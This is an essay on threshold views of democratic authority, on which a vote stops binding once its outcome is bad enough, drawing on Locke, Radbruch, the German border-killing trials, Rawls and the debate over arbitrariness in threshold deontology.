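# Threshold views on which democratic authority lapses when outcomes become bad enough

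## What a threshold view of democratic authority claims

According to threshold views of democratic authority, citizens and officials have a duty to abide by the result of a fair vote even when another way of deciding would have done better, but this duty lapses once the result is worse by a large enough margin. The idea draws on two older debates, one among democratic theorists over why a vote should bind the people who lost it, and one among moral philosophers over whether strict duties give way when keeping them would be disastrous.

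Suppose a coastal country holds a referendum on a sea wall that would raise taxes, and a majority votes against it. The majority is mistaken, because floods cost more than the wall would, and the average household would be $200 a year better off with it. A commission of engineers has the legal power to order the wall anyway, and would make the right decision. Should it leave the wall unbuilt because the voters said no? "Yes" is quite appealing if the loss is $200, less so if it is $20,000, and hardly at all if a storm surge is certain to drown a tenth of the population without the wall. Anyone who thinks the vote settles the matter in the first case but not in the last holds a threshold view.

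### Authority and justification

An authority, in the sense used here, can create duties by issuing directives. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the examples of a law requiring gun owners to hold a licence and a law setting income tax. If the legislature has authority, the gun owner must get the licence even if there is no good reason to require one, and the taxpayer must pay even if the rate is wrong. Viehoff uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's terms to describe the reason such a law provides. The reason is content-independent because it comes from the fact that the legislature passed the law, whatever the merits of the required act. It is also preemptive because it replaces at least some of the considerations the citizen would otherwise weigh. A taxpayer who pays because she has studied the rate and finds it sensible is not deferring to the legislature.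 Democratic authority is the power of a democratic decision to create such a duty because of how the decision was made, even for people who think it mistaken.

Whether a country ought to have democratic institutions is a separate question, that of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, the balance of reasons may favour democracy over oligarchy or dictatorship even if subjects have no duty to obey what a democracy decides. Viehoff illustrates this with a figure he calls the Hobbesian democrat. She wants democratic institutions because she thinks that only democracy treats citizens with equal respect. But she also thinks that a state's authority rests entirely on its capacity to keep order and coordinate people, which a monarchy may do equally well, so she gives democratic decisions no special power to bind. In the sea-wall case, she could defend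 the practice of holding referendums and still deny that this one created a duty for the commission.

Authority also differs from legitimacy. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, calls a state legitimate when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. A state has authority when its commands create duties. A threshold could apply to either, but threshold views of authority are about the duties. On such a view, a tax might become so damaging that citizens no longer have a duty to pay it, but whether the state may still collect it is a separate question.

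Threshold views also presuppose a duty to lose, which needs an argument. Some theorists once thought it a conceptual truth that democratic decisions have authority, but democratic theorists had largely abandoned that position by the time of the 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy*. They now look for a value that democratic procedure serves and that disobedience would damage.

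### Intrinsic and instrumental value

Democracy has instrumental value if it tends to produce good results. One instrumental argument for democracy is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Another is the finding that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Instrumental arguments can also be made against democracy. Plato thought that it rewards skill at winning office over skill at governing.

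The intrinsic value of democracy is the value its procedure has apart from the quality of its results. One account rests on liberty. People have a right to govern themselves, and a group has a right, within limits, to make bad decisions about the life its members share, just as an individual has a right to make some bad decisions about her own life. The more common account rests on equality. People disagree about how to arrange their common affairs, and someone who insists on her own arrangement is in effect claiming to be dictator. An equal vote is a compromise in which everyone gives up that claim. Valentini argues that democracy has intrinsic value only where reasonable disagreement about justice is deep, and has at most instrumental value where disagreement is thin. She thinks deep disagreement is pervasive in actual politics.

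A duty to obey does not follow from equality without further argument. Viehoff rejects the obvious argument, that a person who disobeys privileges her own judgment over everyone else's. He argues that someone who defies a law because it is unjust acts on the injustice, and her judgment is only her means of detecting it. If she turns out to be wrong, she does not claim that her judgment was itself a reason to act. Viehoff argues instead that citizens need common rules, and that by obeying procedures in which everyone has an equal say, they can have such rules without letting unequal power decide their content. He takes the resulting authority to be limited by equality, justice and a requirement of mutual concern among citizens.

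### Between two pure views

Pure instrumentalists hold that only results can justify a political procedure. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) describes a regime as "a tool", to be judged only by what would follow from installing and sustaining it, compared with the available alternatives. The best short argument for this view is that political power is power over other people, and it is hard to see what could justify such power except protecting their interests or rights. If a procedure protects these less well than another would, the fact that many people share the power seems a poor justification to offer someone who suffers as a result.

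Arneson imagines five strangers stranded on a mountain who must rope together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two are novices. The novices demand an equal vote on the route, but the climbers refuse and, being stronger, impose their decisions. Arneson sides with the climbers. He then lowers the stakes, so that a wrong turn means broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and still finds no right to a vote. He reaches the same verdict when the descent lasts a lifetime, so that the climbers' rule is no longer a short emergency measure. If he is right about the low-stakes version, the equal vote had no moral weight in the first place, so a threshold has nothing to limit. But broken bones are not very low stakes. A defender of threshold views would do better to test the case with two safe routes, one slightly slower, and ask whether the climbers may still impose their choice by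 force. The novices' complaint seems to have some substance in that case.

At the other extreme, pure proceduralists hold that a decision is binding only because of how people reached it. Estlund describes approaches on which the merits of democratic decisions lie "in their past". The best short argument for this position again appeals to disagreement. The supporters and opponents of the sea wall disagree about how likely floods are, what a flooded village is worth and how much tax people can bear, so they also disagree about the size of the loss. If a large enough loss could cancel the vote, whoever measured the loss would have the final say, and voters would have an equal say only as long as that person approved of the result.

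The case for a threshold is that both arguments are persuasive about some of the cases and incredible about the rest. If an equal say were worth nothing, a gain of one dollar per household would entitle the engineers to overrule the country, which is hard to believe. It is at least as hard to believe that an equal say is worth losing a tenth of the population. If theEqual procedure's value is real and finite, a large enough loss can exceed it. Most democratic theorists seem to accept some version of this view. According to the political philosopher John Halstead (2017), almost all of them, including those with a reputation as strict proceduralists, accept undemocratic procedures where they are needed to prevent very substantial errors. They disagree about where the limit lies and what explains it.

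### The view as a schema

The common structure is simple. Let D be a democratic decision, and let V stand for the value of an outcome. The outcome loss L is the difference between what the best feasible alternative would have produced and what D produces:

L = V(best feasible alternative) − V(D)

With T as the threshold, the view is then:

D binds unless L > T.

Pure instrumentalism corresponds roughly to T = 0, since any better procedure takes precedence, and pure proceduralism to an infinite T. The first correspondence is rough because instrumentalists like Arneson assess whole regimes over time. If overruling one referendum would wreck the practice of holding them, an instrumentalist may tell the commission to respect a vote that was a mistake when considered on its own. Her reason would be the effects of overruling the voters, and she would still give no weight to the bare fact that they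 had voted. The schema also assumes that D came from a fair procedure, since a rigged referendum has no authority to lose, however small L is.

A threshold view is any view with a finite T above zero. Applying the schema to any case, such as a sea wall, requires settling much more than this.

L needs a unit. Household income is convenient, but money is a poor measure of the harm of drowning, and an average hides who bears the loss. Arneson notes that results can be judged by total pleasure, by well-being and its spread, by the distribution of resources, or by how far people relate to one another as equals. The choice of standard can reverse a verdict. He imagines mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland as a working democracy in which a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. Such a society could be prosperous and still do very badly by the standard of equal relations.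 L must also exclude the value of the procedure itself, because T is already meant to reflect that value, at least in part. If V includes a bonus for outcomes that voters chose, the procedure's value is counted twice, and D will seem to bind more often than it should.

L is also a comparison, and *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) complains that, with a few exceptions, contemporary arguments for democracy are "extremely vague about the relevant comparison set", even though the most compelling rival is arguably the non-democratic meritocracy that exists to some extent in China. Arneson points out that "feasible" is ambiguous too. The best feasible system could be the best that could be set up if enough people could be persuaded to cooperate, or the best that would win sufficient support given what people now believe. Suppose the residents of the coast distrust the engineers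 so much that they would obstruct the building work until the commission gave up. On the first, more permissive reading, the referendum still cost each household $200 a year. On the second, stricter reading, the commission could have delivered nothing better, so L is zero.

Whether the same vote binds also depends on the period over which its costs are counted. Suppose T is $5,000 per household. Rejecting the wall costs each household $1,000 over a five-year parliament, so the vote binds if we count only those years. If we count the wall's thirty-year life, the undiscounted cost is $6,000 and the vote does not bind. Stating T as a share of income would not remove the problem, since we would still have to specify whose income and over how many years.

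Someone then has to judge whether L exceeds T, and preemption makes this difficult. If a law replaces the citizen's own weighing of the merits, she cannot also weigh them each time to find out whether the law still binds her. One answer is that an authority may have a limited purview. Viehoff allows that a directive might displace some kinds of reason and leave others for the subject to consider, though he adds that law normally purports to take all the relevant reasons into account. The citizen would then ignore the ordinary pros and cons of the wall and watch only for signs of disaster. She can misread the signs, so a defender must also say whether D lapses when L in fact exceeds T or when the evidence at the time indicates that it does. Citizens, courts and officials are all possible judges. The engineers know most about floods, but they have a conflict of interest, since the decision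 passes to them if L is found to exceed T.

Finally, the schema leaves open what follows once the duty to comply lapses. Citizens might simply be free to do as they like, or officials might acquire a permission, or even a duty, to put the alternative into effect. The stronger conclusions about officials do not follow from the lapse of D alone, because the voters' rejection can stop being binding without the commission's approval becoming binding. Another of Arneson's cases shows what further argument is needed. A boat full of refugees sinks off a beach, the sunbathers have a duty to help, and only a few people with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that works. The sunbathers must then obey the lifeguards, because that is the only way to fulfil the duty they already have. The commission would need a similar argument, starting from a duty that residents already have to protect one another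 from floods. It would also matter why the vote had lost its authority. The ground of that authority might have been missing (an undercutting limit), or it might have kept some weight but been outweighed by something more important (a countervailing limit). In the second case, the commission might still owe the voters something, such as a fresh vote once the danger had passed.

### The parallel with threshold deontology

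Threshold deontology, a view in ethics, has the same structure. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better consequences, and absolutists among them think this is so whatever the consequences. Threshold deontologists are more moderate and hold that moral duties apply despite worse consequences until those consequences become bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of an agent who may not torture one innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. The threshold is the same for every duty in the simple version of the view, but rises with the seriousness of the wrong in the sliding-scale version. On a sliding scale, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Critics object that any particular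 threshold looks arbitrary.

A threshold view of democracy replaces the duty not to torture with the duty to comply, and the lives at stake with L. Defying a vote is ordinarily a far smaller wrong than torturing someone, so on a sliding scale the threshold T would be much lower for democratic authority than for torture. Where T should lie also depends on who bears the loss, since the people who suffer from a bad vote are partly the people who cast it. The argument from liberty gives those voters some right to their own mistakes, but it gives little support for imposing those mistakes on children, on people across the border, or on residents of the lowest-lying villages who voted for the wall. Two decisions with the same L may therefore differ in how strongly they bind.

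## Early accounts of when unjust rule stops binding, from Locke to Rawls

The idea that people must put up with bad rule until it becomes bad enough is much older than threshold deontology. In the late seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke relied on it in his *Second Treatise of Government* to defend his own theory. Locke held that rulers have their power on trust, and that the people may resist and replace them if they break that trust. To the objection that this doctrine invites constant rebellion, he replied that people who are miserable enough will rebel whatever they have been taught about the sanctity of kings. People who are merely misgoverned, he thought, put up with great mistakes and "many wrong and inconvenient laws", and rise up only after "a long train of abuses, prevarications and artifices, all tending the same way".

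### The long train of abuses

Locke's long train of abuses seems to matter because the abuses share a direction, not because many small wrongs add up to one large one. The mistakes that he says people will bear are already great, and the bad laws already many. When abuses all tend the same way, they "make the design visible to the people", who can then see where their rulers are taking them. Repetition is evidence of intent, and intent is a reason to expect more of the same. For example, ten taxes that each strip the same people of their property are harder to explain as blunders than a single ruinous tax.

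Suppose a country relies on sea walls, and its parliament misjudges flood risk for thirty years, building too much in some years and too little in others. The total loss could be enormous, but the errors would not amount to what Locke called a "long train of abuses", because they would not all tend the same way. Locke would have much more sympathy with a revolt against a parliament that refused to build walls for only three years, but always in districts that had voted for the opposition, even if this did far less damage to the country.

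On this reading, repeated abuses matter only until the design is clear, so people who learn of it in some other way need not wait for abuses to accumulate. Locke emphasizes that William Barclay, a defender of absolute monarchy, concedes that people may prevent harm their king intends to do them. Locke takes this concession to allow resistance "when tyranny is but in design".

Locke also expects little unrest until the harm is general, or at least until most people feel it. The oppression of "here and there an unfortunate man" does not move them. But Locke would probably deny that this man's own duty to obey depends on how many others suffer. In his remarks about the long train, he is predicting when people will revolt, because he is answering an objection about disorder. When he turns to what they have a right to do, he compares rulers who illegally attack their subjects' liberty or property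 to robbers and pirates, and he thinks that such attacks release the subjects from obedience. A single serious breach of trust could apparently end a ruler's authority, even if hardly anyone noticed. A defender of thresholds can still use the long train as a standard of proof. Locke says that anyone who overturns a just government by force must answer for the bloodshed that follows, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence first.

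Locke's limit is an undercutting one, since the breach removes the trust on which the ruler's authority rested. Barclay comes closer to a countervailing limit in one of the passages that Locke quotes. He says that people should endure moderate tyranny but may resist a king who treats them with intolerable cruelty, provided that they act as a body, only defend themselves and keep showing him due reverence. The king remains king, and his subjects may not punish him afterwards. Locke finds this absurd and asks how anyone can strike with reverence. Elsewhere, Barclay says that a king loses his crown altogether if he sets out to destroy his kingdom, as Nero reportedly planned to lay waste to Rome, or if he subjects it to a foreign power.

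### Intolerable injustice

The German jurist Gustav Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, also set the threshold at what is intolerable. He was writing a year after the Nazi regime fell, when courts had to decide how to treat acts that its law had allowed or rewarded. In one of his cases, a justice-department clerk named Puttfarken had reported a merchant named Göttig for writing on a toilet wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, another court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers. Radbruch thought that judges could be guilty of murder in such a case only if they had perverted the law, for instance by applying a statute that was not really law. He therefore needed a way to tell which statutes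 were not really law.

Radbruch starts from three values that law should serve: legal certainty, justice and the public benefit. Even a bad statute has some value, because every statute provides some legal certainty just by existing. He ranks public benefit last. Under his formula, enacted law prevails even when it is unjust and fails to benefit the people, unless its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that it must give way. He says no sharper line is possible.

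Radbruch adds a separate test that he thinks does draw a clear line. Where lawmakers do not even attempt justice, and deliberately betray the equality at its core, the statute is not law at all. Nazi statutes that treated human beings as subhuman failed this test, as did those that threatened death for trivial and grave offences alike. The equality test is an undercutting limit and, like Locke's "long train of abuses", depends on what the rulers were trying to do. The intolerability test is a countervailing limit, because the injustice outweighs the legal certainty that the statute still provides.

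Radbruch saw "frightful dangers for legal certainty" in the idea that a duly enacted statute might not be law. He did not want every judge to strike down statutes on his own initiative, and proposed leaving that to a higher court or to legislation.

Radbruch's formula concerns legal validity, or whether judges should treat a statute as law. A citizen might still have no moral duty to obey a valid statute, though this gap is smaller for Radbruch than for most legal theorists, since he thinks validity and obligation both depend on some value inherent in the statute. A more serious obstacle to using the formula in a theory of democratic authority is that it gives a law no extra weight because people voted for it, and a dictator's statute provides as much legal certainty as a parliament's. Radbruch says the best thing about democracy is that it alone can secure the rule of law. A democratic version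 of the formula would have to add the value of an equal say, and presumably only a greater injustice would then outweigh the statute.

### The border killings in court

German courts returned to the formula after reunification in 1990, when they tried people responsible for killings at the East German border. The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) sets out the history. About two and a half million people fled East Germany between 1949 and 1961. To stop more people from leaving, the state built the Berlin Wall, laid mines, and ordered guards to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross. West German prosecutors put the deaths at 264, and one private group at 938. The victims in this case were unarmed and mostly very young, and several carried only a ladder. Guards who shot them received congratulations, and in some cases medals and extra leave.

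The three defendants had belonged to the East German leadership. They argued that East German law had permitted the shootings. A statute on state borders allowed guards to fire to prevent serious crimes, and in practice the state had used it to justify killing fugitives. The German constitution strictly forbids retroactive punishment, so the defendants claimed that no court could convict them.

Every German court rejected this defence, but not always on the same ground. The Berlin Regional Court in effect applied Radbruch's formula, ruling that the border practice "flagrantly and intolerably" infringed elementary justice and internationally protected human rights. The Federal Court of Justice found the formula hard to apply because it was imprecise, and supplemented it with human rights treaties, one of which East Germany had ratified in 1974. It also held that the borders statute, correctly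 interpreted, had never permitted the shootings. The statute described the use of firearms as the most extreme measure and required guards to preserve life where possible.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the convictions in 1996. It reasoned that the ban on retroactive punishment is strict because citizens can place special trust in criminal statutes passed by a democratic legislature bound to respect fundamental rights. East Germany had no such legislature and had encouraged grave violations of human rights, so in this "wholly exceptional situation" courts could set the ban aside. The court repeated that a merely unjust statute can still be valid because it contributes to order.

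The European Court of Human Rights declined to choose between these approaches. It found that the killings were crimes under East German law when they took place, and that a practice that emptied the written legislation of its substance could not count as law. It also upheld a border guard's conviction, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

Judges at every level thus reached the same verdict, which is some evidence that courts can apply a vague threshold. But these cases were easy, because shooting an unarmed twenty-year-old on a ladder is intolerable on almost any understanding of the word. We cannot infer from the verdicts how the same judges would have treated a law that punished attempted escape with five years in prison. The judges also appealed to treaties that listed particular rights and to East Germany's own prohibition of homicide, rather than relying on the word "intolerable" alone.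 Their success suggests that courts can apply a vague threshold when a more precise standard gives the same answer, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so without such a standard.

The courts also had the advantage of judging after the regime had fallen. Egon Krenz, who briefly led East Germany in 1989, complained of "winner's justice", but the European court pointed out that East Germany's own parliament, democratically elected in 1990, had asked for prosecutions. The border guards were in a harder position than Krenz or the judges, because they had to recognise the limit while under orders, knowing that a successful escape would lead to an investigation by the military prosecutor. A threshold that releases people from a duty does little to help them if they cannot tell when their rulers have crossed it. Radbruch had excused executioners' assistants because it was not their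 job to check whether a sentence was legal, though he also noted that soldiers had no obligation to obey orders that served criminal purposes.

### Sharing the burden of unjust laws

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks why anyone in a nearly just democracy should obey an unjust law, and how far that duty extends. He starts from a natural duty to support just institutions. A just constitution needs some form of majority rule, and majorities make mistakes, whether from ignorance or self-interest. No feasible procedure guarantees just laws, and none would always decide in one person's favour. People choosing a constitution would accept an imperfect procedure because it is better than no agreement at all. Anyone with a duty to support the constitution therefore has a duty to comply with some of the unjust laws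 it produces.

The same reasoning limits the duty. People choosing a constitution would tolerate unjust laws only if the burden of injustice fell more or less evenly on different groups in the long run and was not too heavy in any particular case. They would not accept any denial of basic liberties. Rawls therefore doubts that a permanent minority still has a duty to comply after many years of unjust treatment.

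Suppose a country has five groups of equal size, and its parliament passes twenty equally unjust laws over forty years. If each group suffers from four of them, all the groups share the burden of the system's errors. If one group suffers from all twenty, the total injustice is the same and no single law is any worse, but that group bears the whole burden that the system was supposed to spread. Rawls's condition can distinguish these cases, unlike a threshold applied to one decision at a time.

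Rawls's condition also makes the duty doubtful for only one of the five groups, while the other four may still have to comply with the same laws. The formula "D binds unless L > T" cannot represent this, because it treats a decision as binding on everyone or on no one. It would need a separate loss, and perhaps a separate threshold, for each group. The philosopher Thomas Christiano later made persistent minorities central to his account of where democratic authority ends.

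Rawls also considers duration when he discusses civil disobedience, publicly and non-violently breaking a law to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Other things equal, he says, two minorities have an equally good case for it if they have suffered the same degree of injustice for the same length of time and their normal political appeals have failed equally. But he sets no minimum period, and he would not expect members of a weak minority to try legal methods first if a legislature outlawed their religion. An injustice may therefore have to last for years before it releases people, but a sufficiently severe one can do so at once.

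Rawls gives no figure for how uneven the burden may be or how many years are too many. As Simmons (2010) explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects*, the account covers only constitutional democracies that mostly satisfy Rawls's principles but still contain some serious injustices. This restriction makes permanent minorities an awkward case, because if a minority has suffered for decades, it is fair to doubt whether the society is nearly just. If it is not, Rawls's argument for complying with unjust laws does not apply to anyone there, including people who have suffered nothing.

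### Injustice and forgone prosperity

Locke, Radbruch and Rawls are all mainly concerned with wrongs, and it is not obvious that their limits apply to a country that is merely poorer than it could have been. Suppose voters reject a sea wall every year for thirty years. Each vote is an honest mistake, and the lack of a wall leaves every household $200 a year worse off. On Locke's account, people would bear this loss because there is no design against them to discover. He does call the good of mankind the end of government, and he is willing to treat neglect of the public good as a ground for resistance. But he says this while discussing kings who plan to destroy their own people, which is very different from a mistaken vote on flood defences.

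Radbruch's formula almost explicitly excludes the sea-wall loss, since it holds that a statute prevails even when it fails to benefit the people. In *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy*, Radbruch (1945) had already attacked the doctrine that law is whatever benefits the people. He argued that, in practice, this doctrine turns whatever the authorities consider beneficial into law, including every despotic whim. The engineers' commission, though not despotic, would be making a similar claim if it overrode the voters simply because it knew what was good for them.

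Rawls is reluctant to treat even economic injustice as a ground for civil disobedience. His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and he thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether a policy satisfies it, because the answer depends on economic theory, statistics and "plain hunch". As long as the equal liberties are secure, he would leave such questions to the political process. If the loss from the missing wall falls evenly on everyone, it is even harder to treat as a ground for disobedience on his account, because it may not be an injustice at all.

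The verdicts change if the floods always ruin the same few villages while inland voters save on tax. After enough years, the villagers could invoke Rawls's condition about sharing the burden without showing that anyone meant them harm, provided that leaving them exposed counts as an injustice. On Locke's account, the repeated votes would matter if they revealed a plan against the villagers, though he would not expect the rest of the country to rise up on behalf of so few. The number of years doesn't matter under Radbruch's formula, because a single statute can be intolerable on the day a legislature passes it. None of the three accounts depends on whether the total of the yearly losses has become too large, as a threshold on outcome loss would.

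There are good reasons to treat forgone prosperity differently from injustice, but they become much weaker as the stakes rise. A person who loses the vote or the right to own property has a complaint against whoever took it away, and Rawls notes that such wrongs may be obvious to everyone. A household that is $200 poorer than it might have been may have no complaint against anyone, and it can learn of its loss only from an estimate of what would have happened if the country had built the wall. If a storm surge is certain to drown a tenth of the population, however, the engineers do not need a subtle estimate, and it hardly matters that the voters meant no harm. To explain why the vote would then stop binding the commission, a defender of a threshold view must argue that bad consequences can override a duty even when nobody has acted unjustly.

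## Threshold deontology and the charge of arbitrariness, 1974 to the present

Moral philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether bad consequences can override a duty that protects an innocent person. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to bring about a better result. He left open whether people may cross those limits to avert a moral catastrophe, and what a theory with such an exception would look like.

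In a 1989 article on torture, the legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist and thought that torturing an innocent person might even be obligatory past the threshold, as Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*. But in a later passage that Cook (2017) quotes in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Moore says that almost no decision an Israeli security interrogator will actually face would reach the threshold, and that below it his ban on torturing the innocent is as absolute as an absolutist's. He compares the threshold to the top of a dam. Water can rise behind the dam for a long time before it spills over and floods anything.

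Much of the appeal of thresholds comes from the weakness of the alternatives. An absolutist can accept the catastrophe, as Kant did when he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this and the threshold view the only very plausible responses open to a deontologist, and says the rest have the flavour of evasion. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider doing wrong to avert a disaster, and Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality and people in them just act. Neither view would much help the engineers in the sea-wall case, who must decide whether to respect the referendum before the storm surge arrives.

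Critics of thresholds mainly object that the line seems to fall in an arbitrary place, that it can give people a reason to put others in danger, that it leaves unclear how to reason once the stakes have passed it, and that the view may be consequentialism under another name.

### A thousand lives or nine hundred

If someone may torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives, why not to save nine hundred? The philosopher Anthony Ellis pressed this kind of question in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone else. In Act 1 the murder saves one hostage, in Act 2 it saves two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a planeload of 400. A threshold deontologist will say that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. She then seems committed to four claims:

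1. The murder becomes right at some number of hostages.
2. Nothing justifies choosing one number over another.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims cannot all be true. Ellis thinks nothing could justify a particular number because the two sides of the comparison have no common measure. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whereas the hostages' deaths matter as consequences. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how urgent the trip must be, but they know what they are disagreeing about, because the speed limit and the trip are both meant to protect people from death and injury.

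One reply is that a wise person can judge where the line falls without a formula. Ellis answers that the person would still need some basis for the judgement, and that talk of "weighing" the wrong against the deaths only restates the problem. Another reply is that there is a correct number, say 27, but we do not know why it is correct. Ellis finds this bizarre. Someone who believes that a fetus becomes a person at a precise moment can at least say that we might not understand what it is to be a person. In the hostage case we already know how many people will die and what murder is, and it is hard to imagine what further fact could make 27 the correct number.

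Nobody seems to have derived such a number, so Ellis is right about that. But his argument would also count against many views without thresholds. Anyone who cares about both how well off people are and how equally they share it has to say how much of one to give up for the other, and has no obvious way to derive the rate. Ellis himself doubts that the measurements consequentialism needs are clearly coherent. For democratic authority, only pure instrumentalism and pure proceduralism avoid the problem, and both are hard to believe for other reasons. Any view that gives weight to both the vote and the flood may have to include an unexplained number.

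The most popular reply to Ellis is that there is no exact number. A man who gains hairs one at a time eventually stops being bald, though no single hair makes the difference. Perhaps the murder likewise changes gradually from wrong to right. Ellis allows that this is possible, and even describes intermediate acts (between saving 56 people and saving 57, one could save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel). Deontologists have not usually described the change as gradual. Thomas Nagel suggests a threshold at perhaps fifty deaths, and Nozick later said that he had never imagined the transition as smooth. But Ellis's main answer is that a range needs explaining as much as a point does. We know roughly where red becomes orange, even though any exact line would be arbitrary. In the hostage case, he says, putting the change somewhere between 50 and 60 is as arbitrary as putting it at 56.

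*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* reaches a similar conclusion about a different threshold, the amount of some capacity, such as autonomy, that a being needs before it matters morally in its own right. A threshold is arbitrary if we cannot adequately justify its level. It is vague if there is no fact about whether some levels of the capacity fall above or below it. A vague threshold can also be arbitrary. If beings with a capacity between 4 and 6 are borderline cases, we still have to explain why the borderline cases start at 4. According to the article, vagueness is harmless when a parent tells a child to play outside until it gets dark, but much less acceptable when a great deal depends on whether the threshold has been met.

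Vagueness therefore resolves only part of the complaint. If the threshold is vague, nobody should expect a morally decisive 27th hostage, and the lack of an exact number does not show that there is no threshold. But vagueness does not explain why the change happens around fifty deaths rather than five thousand.

### Stringency, sliding scales and the threat of collapse

Alexander also complained that thresholds are ad hoc, because deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the same principle applies above and below the threshold: the most stringent obligation takes precedence. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save two lives, but less stringent than the duty to save a million. If deontologists already need this principle to explain why duties usually override good consequences, they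 add nothing new by saying that consequences sometimes take precedence.

This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc, but it does not show where they lie. Moore recognises that stringency needs a definition that does not beg the question. If the "more stringent" obligation is just the one that wins, his principle amounts only to the claim that the winning obligation wins. In the sea-wall case, he could say that the duty to respect the referendum gives way when the duty to protect residents becomes more stringent, but the engineers would still not know whether $5,000 per household is enough.

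A sliding scale goes a little further, because it relates the thresholds for different duties to one another. In its simplest form, w is the seriousness of the wrong, B is the harm it would prevent, and k is a constant. The act is permissible when:

B > k × w

Suppose that k is 50 and that murder has a seriousness of one life. Murder is then permissible only when more than fifty lives are at stake, and a wrong one-thousandth as serious is permissible only when the harm at stake is worth more than a twentieth of a life. Having one unexplained number is better than having a separate one for every duty, but k and the scale of seriousness both still need a justification.

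The philosopher Samantha Brennan, whose work Cook discusses, counts benefits towards B only if each person who benefits has more than some minimum at stake and at least one of them has as much at stake as the victim. Cook rejects both conditions. He thinks that a million headaches are some reason to do what would prevent them, even if they could never justify a murder. He also points out that on Brennan's view it would be wrong to cut off one person's arm to save a million other people's thumbs, but the thumbs might count if another person's arm were also at stake. The disagreement matters for the sea wall because drowning easily meets Brennan's conditions, but small financial losses might not. If ten million households each lose $200 a year, the country loses $2 billion a year. Cook would presumably count all of it, whereas Brennan's minimum might exclude every household's share, and then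 no number of households would be enough to overrule the vote.

The sliding scale is also the version most open to the charge that threshold deontology is really consequentialism. The condition B > k × w is equivalent to B − k × w > 0, so a consequentialist who counted her own wrongs at k times their ordinary weight would reach the same verdicts. The encyclopedia entry says it can perhaps be shown that sliding scales are equivalent, in this sense, to the kind of consequentialism the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1982.

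The more a defender of a threshold says about how to compare wrongs with harms, the better she can explain where the line falls, but the more her view looks like ordinary weighing. If she refuses to compare them, her view stays distinct from consequentialism, but she has no explanation for where the line falls.

Cook replies that a theory can give some weight to consequences and still be mainly deontological. If one murder is justified only when it prevents at least fifty deaths, he says, the ratio is 50 to 1, and someone who murders to save more people than that still does something intrinsically wrong, though it is right all things considered. The ratio seems beside the point, since a theory that counts a murder fifty times as heavily as a death still weighs one against the other. The claim that the act remains intrinsically wrong is more promising, and Johnson (2019) builds a fuller reply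 on it in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*.

Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because the device that will stop a bomb is inside the bystander's body. We admire Claudia if she acts with pride and without hesitation, but we worry about Janik if he does. Johnson thinks he should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, a mixture of guilt, shame, anguish and pride at having done something terrible but necessary. The duty not to kill has not disappeared, because it still shapes how Janik should feel and what he may owe afterwards.

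Johnson admits that a consequentialist might say the same about Janik's feelings, so she adds an argument for why there should be a threshold at all. Deontologists usually forbid killing the bystander out of respect for his dignity. But the people near the bomb have dignity too, and respecting them means taking them into account. Johnson thinks it is insincere to claim to do so if no number of them could change the decision. An absolutist could reply that their lives would change her decision in other situations, for instance if she had to choose which of two groups to rescue. Johnson has to insist that they must be able to change it in this one, which the absolutist denies. Still, if Johnson's argument works, the threshold comes from the same value as the duty it limits, not from consequentialism. She does not say where the threshold is, and leaves that to a process of adjusting principles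 and judgements about cases until they fit together.

Her argument adapts well to democracy. Someone who thinks that a vote binds because citizens are equals can say that this includes the residents of the lowest-lying villages, and that a rule under which their deaths could never count against a referendum does not treat them as equals. The argument works much less well for forgone prosperity. Johnson thinks that things without dignity cannot count directly towards a threshold, so it may be wrong to break someone's little finger to save a species of tree, unless people or animals would suffer from its loss. National income has no dignity either, so a fall in it would have to count through its effects on particular people, which may not be much for a household that is $200 poorer.

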